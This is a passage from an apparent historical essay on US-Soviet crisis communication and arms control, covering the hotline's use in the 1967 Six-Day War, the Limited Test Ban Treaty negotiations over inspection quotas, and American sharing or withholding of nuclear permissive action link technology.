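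There was also nothing to verify. Unlike hiding a bomb under a disarmament treaty, neglecting one end of a telegraph line would gain a state very little, and the other side would notice at the next daily test. The imbalance in missiles did not matter. Nor did the order of steps, which had caused so much trouble in 1946, because both ends of the line had to open together.

A government could lie over the hotline, but it could already lie through an ambassador. The memorandum required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but the leader did not have to reply. The agreement was very shallow because each side gave up almost nothing. The hotline is a counterexample to the claim that security framing always prevents cooperation with a rival, but it is consistent with the claim that such framing allows only shallow agreements.

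### The Six-Day War, June 1967

The hotline was first used seriously during a war between other countries. On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria, while the United States was close to Israel. Simon and Simon point out that the Soviet leadership did not use the hotline during more than three weeks of rising tension, when a message might have done some good. President Lyndon Johnson did not use it either. He wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, through ordinary channels on 28 May and got no answer to his appeal for parallel action.

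Israel attacked on 5 June. At 7:59 that morning, Washington received a message from Kosygin asking the United States to use its influence with Israel to stop the fighting. The State Department's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive message since the line opened, though the Arms Control Association dates the first use to Kennedy's assassination in 1963. Johnson replied that he would use all his influence to end the fighting (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*).

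American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, and on their advice the message went to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was at the White House during the exchanges and later learned that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Davis recorded the story in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1968).

Over six days the two leaders exchanged 19 messages, and the Americans also used the line to resend a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister. The messages were short, with Soviet ones averaging 99 words in Russian and American ones 167 in English.

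**Aircraft carriers.** On 6 June Egypt accused American carrier aircraft of joining the Israeli attacks, and the Soviet press repeated similar charges. Johnson complained to Kosygin and added, "Since you know where our carriers are, I hope you can put Cairo right". Soviet ships had been following the carriers since 2 June, and their crews could see that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from the fighting. Moscow asked the crews, who confirmed the American account, and the Soviet media stopped repeating the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept refuting it.

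Two days later Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American navy ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers launched aircraft towards the area, and Soviet observers might have taken the launch for an American entry into the war. At 11:17 Johnson told Kosygin that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft" and asked him to inform the proper parties. About an hour later Kosygin answered that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

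Johnson's description left out that the commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, had authorized his pilots that morning to destroy forces attacking the *Liberty* if necessary. The commander had ordered the strikes recalled about half an hour before Johnson's message went out. An American official had also telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the news at 10:15, before the hotline carried it, though Simon and Simon found that Kosygin himself first heard of the attack through the hotline.

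By 10 June 1967, Israeli troops were advancing into Syria despite a cease-fire resolution. Kosygin wrote to Johnson that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would make "an independent decision", which might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". He added that Moscow would warn Israel that it was ready to take necessary actions, "including military". Moscow sent the message at 8:48 Washington time and Johnson had it at 9:05, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

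Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record* (1968), recorded CIA director Richard Helms's recollection of the meeting that followed in the White House Situation Room. Helms remembered people speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. While Johnson was out of the room, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson returned and approved the move, and McNamara gave the order by telephone. Another official left to press the Israeli ambassador for a cease-fire.

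Johnson's written answer was calm and made no threat or mention of the fleet, although some advisers had worried that a polite reply would look like backing down. He told Kosygin that Israel had promised to stop and that its officials believed the firing had ceased. Kosygin replied that this was "not borne out", because his contacts in Damascus reported an offensive. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Tension fell only after the Americans saw, on the televised UN Security Council session, that Israel had accepted UN arrangements for a cease-fire. The fighting then died down.

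It is hard to say how much the hotline contributed to this. Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that evening that clear signs of American anxiety had also influenced the Israelis. Kosygin's threat may therefore have helped by making Washington push Israel harder, though it also risked a clash between the superpowers. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed American response.

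### Broader use than its designers intended

Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow used the hotline much more broadly than its designers intended. Soviet leaders sent useful information over it, but they also used it to state negotiating positions, blame Israel, stall and threaten force. They treated it as an ordinary diplomatic tool. Two weeks after the war, Johnson suggested yearly summits. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

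Their evidence is strongest for 10 June, because the threat is in the text of the message. It is weaker for their suggestion that the Soviet leadership prepared the first message in advance, perhaps to give the Arab armies time to win. They note that Kosygin had inspected the machine before the war and remarked that it might soon be needed, and that his message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt when Syria and Jordan had already joined in. But they concede that Moscow may not yet have known about Syria and Jordan, and there are few reliable Soviet records to check the suggestion against.

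The hotline's speed also caused problems, because ordinary diplomacy could not keep up. On 6 June Kosygin asked Johnson for an Israeli withdrawal as well as a cease-fire. Johnson's reply, which backed a resolution calling for both, reached Moscow only after the two countries' UN delegates had begun meeting in New York. Moscow then allowed its delegate to accept a cease-fire alone if he could not get both, and he settled for that. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the withdrawal clause if Moscow had held out for it. On 10 June a KGB officer in Washington arranged lunch with an American official to learn how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time they met, the leaders had settled the matter over the hotline.

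American leaders were no more restrained. Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that during the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". In it Nixon warned that time was "of the essence" to avoid consequences that neither side wanted. Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither message fits the working paper's idea of a link for preventing misunderstanding.

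### Does a hotline make a crisis safer?

Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit", which can calm a crisis or inflame it depending on what leaders send. He also cites the argument, from a 2014 Chatham House report, that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved. The 1967 record only partly supports this. Kosygin did not have to trust Johnson about the carriers because Soviet ships could see them. He had no such check on Johnson's report that Israel had stopped firing, and he rejected it. Reassurance worked best when the other government could confirm it from its own sources, which is less demanding than trust.

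The threat of 10 June does not show that the hotline made matters worse, either. Kosygin could have sent it through an ambassador or announced it publicly, which would have made it harder for both leaders to back down. With the delays of 1962, a deadline of a few hours might have passed before Johnson could answer. But a fast line may also have tempted Kosygin to set such a short deadline.

Schelling's case for the hotline held even if leaders behaved badly in a crisis. He had argued since the 1950s that two countries could keep a war limited only if they had some way to agree on the limits, and that ending a nuclear war nobody had intended would be harder than any problem a modern country had faced. Both tasks would require communication when ordinary channels might be gone and it would be too late to build new ones. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he wrote that probably no measure mattered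 more to arms control than making sure adversaries could still talk if war broke out.

This is a good argument for having a link, but the actual hotline was poorly suited to the purpose. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategic analyst Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. For nearly three decades, the two governments had kept a line that was useful before a war but likely to fail during one. Ball thought a sturdier system would cost almost nothing compared with its value.

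## The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Unlike the hotline, a ban on nuclear tests would have restricted both countries' armed forces by taking away their main way of improving nuclear weapons. American security officials argued about it for five years. Some thought testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, while others thought an unlimited arms race was more dangerous than a ban the Soviets might break. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) covers the dispute through 65 American documents. The treaty of August 1963 let the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain keep testing, but only underground.

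### The Conference of Experts

The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a plan for general disarmament. In March 1958 it announced that it was halting its own tests and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. Eisenhower first wanted to know whether violations could be detected, so scientists from both alliances met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Western governments hoped to repeat the technical success of this meeting in the surprise attack talks that autumn.

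The experts agreed that an explosion could be detected by its sound waves, radio signal, radioactive debris and ground tremor. Underground tests were the hardest to identify because only seismic instruments could detect them from far away, and their tremors look much like earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward, so analysts can rule one out if the ground first moved inward, but small tremors often leave no clear first movement.

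In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville describes how the two sides agreed on a network of control posts. The Western delegation wanted about 650 posts around the world to tell one-kiloton explosions (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) from earthquakes. The Soviets proposed 100. The Western delegation then suggested a limit of five kilotons for underground tests, which it estimated would require 160 to 170 posts. The Soviets estimated 130 but accepted the Western figure.

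The experts reported that a network of 170 posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground tests of five kilotons or more. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more. Even then, 20 to 100 tremors a year at or above the five-kiloton level would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. They would look for newly used tunnels and mine shafts, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

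Scoville thought that agreeing to inspection was perhaps the most important Soviet concession. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. They changed their minds, partly because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted. But the experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

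### The deadlock over inspections

Negotiations on a treaty opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days all three nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Soviet delegates wanted a veto over each inspection. The Americans soon had their own complaint, because their latest underground tests seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic about detection. Air Force analysts now believed that far more Soviet earthquakes resembled small explosions than previously thought. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavity. In theory, this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more, according to the National Academies. A ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

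The Soviet delegates dismissed the new findings as an excuse to prevent agreement. They were right to challenge the earthquake numbers. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later told senators that the old estimate had been about two and a half times too high. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force's work was so secret that no one found the error for several years. Treating the subject as a security matter did harm the negotiations here, because secrecy hid a mistake that made a ban look harder to verify.

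In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing to ban all but small underground tests. The United States wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the proposed size limit, or about 20 a year. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, but by then the U-2 incident had soured relations. Under Kennedy, the Americans said they might accept as few as 12. In late 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer and insisted on national means of verification (each state's own sensors and intelligence).

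In December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, which Dean denied. The Americans lowered their demand to eight to ten, and then to seven. Kennedy privately authorized his negotiators to settle for five. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argues that by halving its quota, the United States had shown that the earlier number had no basis.

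The two sides disagreed about inspection itself as well as the number of inspections. In March 1963 Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets saw inspection as a one-sided concession, because the United States was an open society and they could learn a great deal about it without inspections (*Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring spies into his country. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was right to suspect the American motive, since Eisenhower had hoped inspections would get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The Soviets had rejected Open Skies over the same concern about spying.

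### What a quota could catch

Suppose 100 unidentified tremors occur in a year and some are secret tests. If inspectors visit *k* of the 100 at random, each secret test has a *k*/100 chance of a visit. With *n* secret tests, the chance that the inspectors miss them all is (1 − *k*/100)ⁿ, so the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *k*/100)ⁿ.

With 20 inspections, the chance of catching a single hidden test is 20 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of five is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). With three inspections, those chances fall to 3 percent and about 14 percent (1 − 0.97⁵).

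| Inspections a year | One hidden test | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

These figures assume, for simplicity, that every secret test shows up as one of the 100 tremors, that all the tremors look equally suspicious, and that inspectors always go to the right place and recognize a test site. The formula also treats each test as a separate draw, although inspectors would not visit the same site twice. Correcting for that raises the 67 percent figure only to 68 percent.

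The assumptions about the inspectors are much too generous. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* lists four probabilities that McNamara had said must be considered: that instruments detect the test, that officials select it for inspection, that the area they search contains the site, and that the team finds the evidence. The chance of success is the product of the four. Using figures from a Defense Department paper, Smith calculated that five inspections a year would give one chance in 100 of discovering a violation, and that six would give three in 100 under more favourable assumptions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in February 1963 that the proposed search areas were so small that more than half of the inspections of real test sites would fail. That estimate alone reduces the 20 percent in the table to less than 10 percent.

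Assuming that inspectors would choose sites at random understates their chances of catching a test. Fisher's staff started with the roughly 170 Soviet tremors in an average year and discarded those that were too deep, out at sea or otherwise unlikely to be tests. That left 30 to 40 suspicious ones. Seven inspections would cover about a fifth of these, the same share as 20 out of 100. The Joint Chiefs opposed narrowing the list. They said that if the Americans ruled out tremors in the Arctic, the Soviets would know to test there. Fisher replied, in effect, that the United States would keep the right to inspect any of the 170.

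A quota also did not have to catch most violations to be useful. A government that expected a world scandal if inspectors caught it might not accept even a 14 percent risk, especially if it faced that risk every year. Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". But nobody could calculate how much risk he would accept, so officials who agreed on the odds of detection could still disagree on how large the quota should be.

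### Leaving out underground tests

The idea of a limited ban came partly from people who wanted to keep testing. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, proposed banning atmospheric tests but allowing underground ones until a ban on them could be verified. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told him this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for abandoning a full ban. Eisenhower nevertheless offered the Soviets a version of McCone's proposal that April. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961 and a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater in August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, suspected that the Soviets had less experience of testing underground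 and would have lost more by having to move their tests there.

A ban that exempted underground tests did not need inspectors, because nobody had to tell a bomb from an earthquake. Ground stations could pick up the sound and radio signal of an atmospheric explosion, and aircraft over international waters could collect its debris. Underwater microphones could detect even small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 kilometres away. In *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), the Joint Chiefs accepted that on-site verification was "no longer applicable" to such a ban. They still worried about small tests in remote places and thought that proving a violation to the world would be difficult.

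Moscow changed its position after Kennedy's American University speech on 10 June 1963, in which he asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Cold War. He announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Norman Cousins, an editor who had met Khrushchev secretly to help break the deadlock over inspections, influenced the text. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and according to the JFK Library, the Soviet government broadcast a full translation.

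On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban in the three environments. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman leading for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. They raised a comprehensive ban first, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the talks turned to the limited ban. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which the Western negotiators put off. The three sides agreed on a text within ten days. It allowed a state to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests.

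### McNamara against the Joint Chiefs

As secretary of defense, McNamara argued for a ban on military grounds. In a memorandum to Kennedy in about July 1962, he wrote that a comprehensive ban was likely to favour the United States, which was ahead in fitting more explosive power into smaller weapons. Such a ban would slow progress on both sides and make it harder for the Soviets to catch up. An atmospheric ban would let the Americans keep testing underground without worrying about secret Soviet tests there. McNamara also feared that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries, and he thought a ban was necessary but not sufficient to stop this. Burr and Montford recount that he told a meeting of senior officials on 17 April 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

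General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the same meeting that the Chiefs opposed the treaty as contrary to the national interest. In his record of the discussion, CIA director McCone described Rusk as lukewarm and noted that nobody else took a position. Three days later the Chiefs set out their reasons in a memorandum to McNamara. They did not object to a fully effective ban, but said the proposed one would leave the Soviets free to test in secret below the level that American instruments could detect. Such tests could produce new tactical weapons and components for missile defence. If the Soviets alone had such a defence, they could put much more military pressure on the West. The Soviets also had a lead in very large bombs. The Chiefs concluded that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in every area "only through an energetic test program in all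 environments".

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs both feared the Soviet Union and both appealed to national security, so the security framing alone cannot explain why they disagreed. They weighed different risks. The Chiefs compared the treaty with a world in which continued testing kept the United States ahead. McNamara doubted that the lead would last if both sides kept testing, and he also considered the danger that other countries might get the bomb.

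The limited ban met the Chiefs' objection about underground cheating, but they still wanted to test in every environment. On 9 July, with Harriman about to leave for Moscow, Kennedy worried that the Chiefs would meet and declare the treaty a threat, and that the news would leak. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said, on a tape described in the JFK Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007). A week later the Chiefs did conclude that such a ban would be "militarily disadvantageous". They wrote that it could serve the national interest only if "overriding nonmilitary considerations" favoured it.

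By 12 August they had found some. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Chiefs still thought the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. But they judged that secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the overall balance. They also hoped that the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. They supported ratification if the government adopted four safeguards:

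- an "aggressive" and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Carl Kaysen, a White House official who went to Moscow with Harriman, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". Under the third safeguard, the government spent 30 years maintaining ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff for atmospheric tests it never carried out. That safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. The first safeguard mattered more, because it committed the United States to testing aggressively underground, the only environment where the treaty still allowed tests.

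### The Senate

Congress was already treating the number of inspections as a test of patriotism. J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained to Rusk in March 1963 that anyone who favoured fewer than a certain number was considered "soft on communism". This is some of the best evidence from the test ban negotiations that security framing makes cooperation harder. Each American concession on inspections was politically damaging at home, even when better data about earthquakes justified it.

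The limited treaty avoided that argument, and the administration defended it as a gain in security. Kennedy told the country on 26 July that it was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". McNamara gave the Senate his "unequivocal support" for it on 13 August, according to *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. He said American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior", with warheads in the tens of thousands, and that the treaty would help keep them so. The physicist Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Republicans on the far right attacked the treaty. Supporters had to assure the Senate that it left the armed forces free to use their weapons. Fulbright said in the floor debate, according to the US Senate's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, that it was not a "ban-the-bomb treaty" and would not affect what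 the country did in a war.

On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds. Burr and Montford believe that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed a treaty, and Kennedy evidently feared the same. It is unclear from the vote how many senators the Chiefs persuaded, since the public also supported the treaty by then. But the administration had to win over the military before the vote, and it did so with promises about weapons.

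### Fallout and China

Fallout was another reason for a treaty, alongside security arguments. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with about twice the expected force. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill with radiation sickness, and radiation probably contributed to one man's death. In 1959 Americans learned of radioactive deposits in wheat and milk. A 2001 study by American health agencies, which Burr and Montford cite, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

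Protest spread around the world, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on testing. Eisenhower felt the pressure as early as May 1954, when he told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Dulles asked in 1958 whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Without this pressure, neither president would probably have spent so long on a measure that his military disliked.

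Fallout also helps to explain which tests the treaty banned. The debris that alarmed the public also let governments detect each other's tests, so a ban on the tests that caused most of the fallout needed no inspectors. But fallout does not explain when the treaty was signed. People had been protesting for nine years, and Khrushchev had refused a similar treaty only 11 months before he signed one. American opinion also wavered, and in a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans approved of testing by two to one. When Rusk listed the reasons for a ban to the Senate in March 1963, he put fallout second, behind the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons.

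China explains the timing better, at least on the Soviet side. The Sino-Soviet alliance was breaking down, and China was building a nuclear bomb. Deng Xiaoping was in talks with Soviet leaders at about the same time as Harriman and vigorously attacked Moscow's positions. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador much the same at an embassy reception. Moscow also hoped a ban would keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

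Kennedy wanted a treaty that would put pressure on China to stop its nuclear programme. Sherman Kent, a CIA official, pointed out that the Soviets also had reason to fear a Chinese bomb. If China attacked an American ally, the Soviets would have to abandon China or risk a nuclear war with the United States. Schelling had listed keeping third parties from dragging both sides into war as one of their common interests. But the two governments had different aims. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and said the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs valued the treaty as a way to divide the Communist bloc, which was not Khrushchev's purpose.

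The motive was therefore security, but it concerned a third country more than the danger the two superpowers posed to each other. Between Khrushchev's refusal in August 1962 and his acceptance in July 1963, the Cuban missile crisis took place, the talks on inspections failed, Kennedy gave his speech and the quarrel with Beijing worsened. The American documents cannot show which of these mattered most to Khrushchev.

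### What the treaty ended and what it left alone

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, after the moratorium collapsed. After the treaty, all three stopped testing in the atmosphere. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, conclude that the treaty achieved its main purpose of reducing fallout. It did not stop China or France, which both refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980, while France continued atmospheric testing until 1974.

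The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford write that it made underground testing routine, and *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in those later talks, notes that the limited ban set no limit on the size of underground explosions. Each side gave up more than it had for the hotline. The Americans, for example, could no longer test very large bombs or study some effects of nuclear explosions on missile silos. But both sides could go on designing new warheads, and McNamara had recommended the treaty partly because it would help to preserve the American lead. A comprehensive ban, which would have required both sides to give up far more, failed. That fits the version of the claim in which security framing allows only shallow agreements, although the difficulty of inspecting a closed country would have been an obstacle to a comprehensive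 ban under any framing.

The limited treaty may also have made a comprehensive one harder to get. Kimball and Boese write that public pressure for further limits fell once the visible explosions stopped. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In a later memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against accepting a comprehensive ban without adequate verification, and noted that the United States had committed itself to seeking one when it still had strategic superiority. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

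## Sharing permissive action links with the Soviet Union, and withholding them from China

While the test ban talks dragged on, American officials also tried to make Soviet nuclear weapons safer without a treaty. They told Soviet scientists about the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that the United States had just begun to put on its weapons in Europe. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with the same technology twenty years later, American officials refused. The United States and China were by then on much better terms than the superpowers had been in 1962, so hostility alone cannot explain why the United States helped the Soviet Union but not China.

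### How the locks changed

PALs began as a way to control weapons stationed with allies. In about 1960 a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO airfields with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. On one runway they found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready for take-off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

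In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks project priority over almost everything else the government was building.

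The earliest devices were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half the code. Next came electromechanical switches, which a crew opened by plugging in a portable device and entering a number. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, and someone entering one every five seconds could try them all in about 14 hours. Engineers therefore limited the number of attempts. If a lock allows five guesses, an intruder has one chance in 2,000 of opening it with a four-digit code and one in 200,000 with a six-digit code. Some later locks used 12 digits.

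An intruder might also try to go around the lock. The first PALs were accessories that technicians could add to an existing bomb. They were attached to the weapon's electrical circuits, and a skilled person could have bypassed them. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a system that would make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that it would work. Designers of later weapons made the lock part of the bomb's design, burying it deep inside and adding a protective skin. Breaking through the skin or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

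PALs do not prevent accidents. Designers use other devices for that, such as sensors that distinguish a missile's flight from a fall off a truck.

The American armed forces long resisted the locks. They eventually accepted them, partly because they could spread locked weapons among more sites in a crisis, making the weapons harder to destroy, and still control their use. Installation was slow. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to fit PALs to the country's new long-range missiles until they had seen a feasibility report. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PAL.

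### Telling Moscow

John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963, Americans raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference and at a meeting in Chicago. Pugwash is an international network of scientists who meet informally to reduce the risk of war. None of this required negotiation or Senate consent. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) classes what the Americans shared as basic technology.

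The Pentagon argued, as Schelling had, that better Soviet control of nuclear weapons would make Americans safer too. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could kill a great many Americans, and in a crisis either government might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. John Morse, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, argued more generally in 1971, while discussing help for France, that the United States should always work on weapons safety with interested allies and "even with our potential enemies on occasions".

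The main security objection was that better locks might encourage Moscow to keep more weapons ready to fire. American experience gave this some support, since the American armed forces had accepted locks partly because they allowed weapons to be dispersed more freely. Suppose a lock cuts the chance of unauthorized use by 90 percent for each weapon on alert. If Moscow responds by putting five times as many weapons on alert, the total risk still falls by half. If it puts ten times as many on alert, the benefit disappears. A higher alert level also increases the risk that leaders who have the codes will order a launch because of a false alarm, which no lock can prevent. But the objection matters only if the locks caused Moscow to raise its alert level, and it had many other reasons to do so.

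It is uncertain how much the disclosures changed Soviet practice, because there is little public evidence of when the Soviet Union fitted coded locks or whether the American example prompted it to. Soviet leaders who worried about their own officers might have built them anyway. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that in 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues suggested that China might have received help with PALs from Russia. Their suggestion assumes that Russia had such locks to share, but it was a guess made three decades after McNaughton's speech, and it leaves open where Soviet engineers got the idea.

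The disclosures are therefore a counterexample to the claim that security framing always prevents cooperation. Defence officials helped an armed enemy for the sake of national security, at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War. The counterexample is modest, because the officials gave away very little and the Soviets only had to listen.

### Simple and complex technology

Ding tried to explain why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. Earlier scholars focused on the motives of the government giving the help. That government might fear that helping would signal approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other states to build them, or that the recipient would take more risks once its weapons were safer. Helping might also hurt it politically. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters.

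A speaker can explain the idea of a simple coded switch at a conference, but a modern lock is so closely tied to the warhead's design that engineers can't help much without getting close to secrets about how the weapon works. They also need to pass on tacit knowledge, which documents alone cannot convey. According to Ding, this takes regular technical cooperation, through which engineers come to trust each other enough to share such knowledge without revealing sensitive information. A government that wants to help may still fail because its engineers lack these relationships. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI.

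Ding tests the theory on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior figures.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |

The comparison between Russia and China is the most useful because it involves complex technology, the same American laboratories and much of the same decade. The Soviet case is less informative. It shows that countries can share a simple idea without much trust, but the United States also had an unusually strong reason to share it just after the Cuban crisis. None of the four cases involves the United States withholding a simple technology, the result that would most clearly count against the theory.

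The question of sharing was hardest with Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Agnew thought the United States should help Pakistan get permissive action links too: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and helping it could have looked like a reward for staying out. American and Pakistani weapons engineers also had no long record of working together, and Pakistani officials suspected that American hardware might hide a switch for disabling their warheads. Both the political and technical explanations predict a refusal, so the case is not evidence for one over the other.

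### China's request

China first asked for PALs through Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979. In 1982, according to Hecker, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He went as a private citizen, and his hosts asked him for help with PALs. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the NPT did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

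The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts China as a nuclear weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy laws were probably a more serious obstacle.

In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making sure their weapons would work, and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive around its core would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The Chinese warheads did not appear to meet this standard, nor did they seem to contain the less sensitive explosives that better withstand fire and impact.

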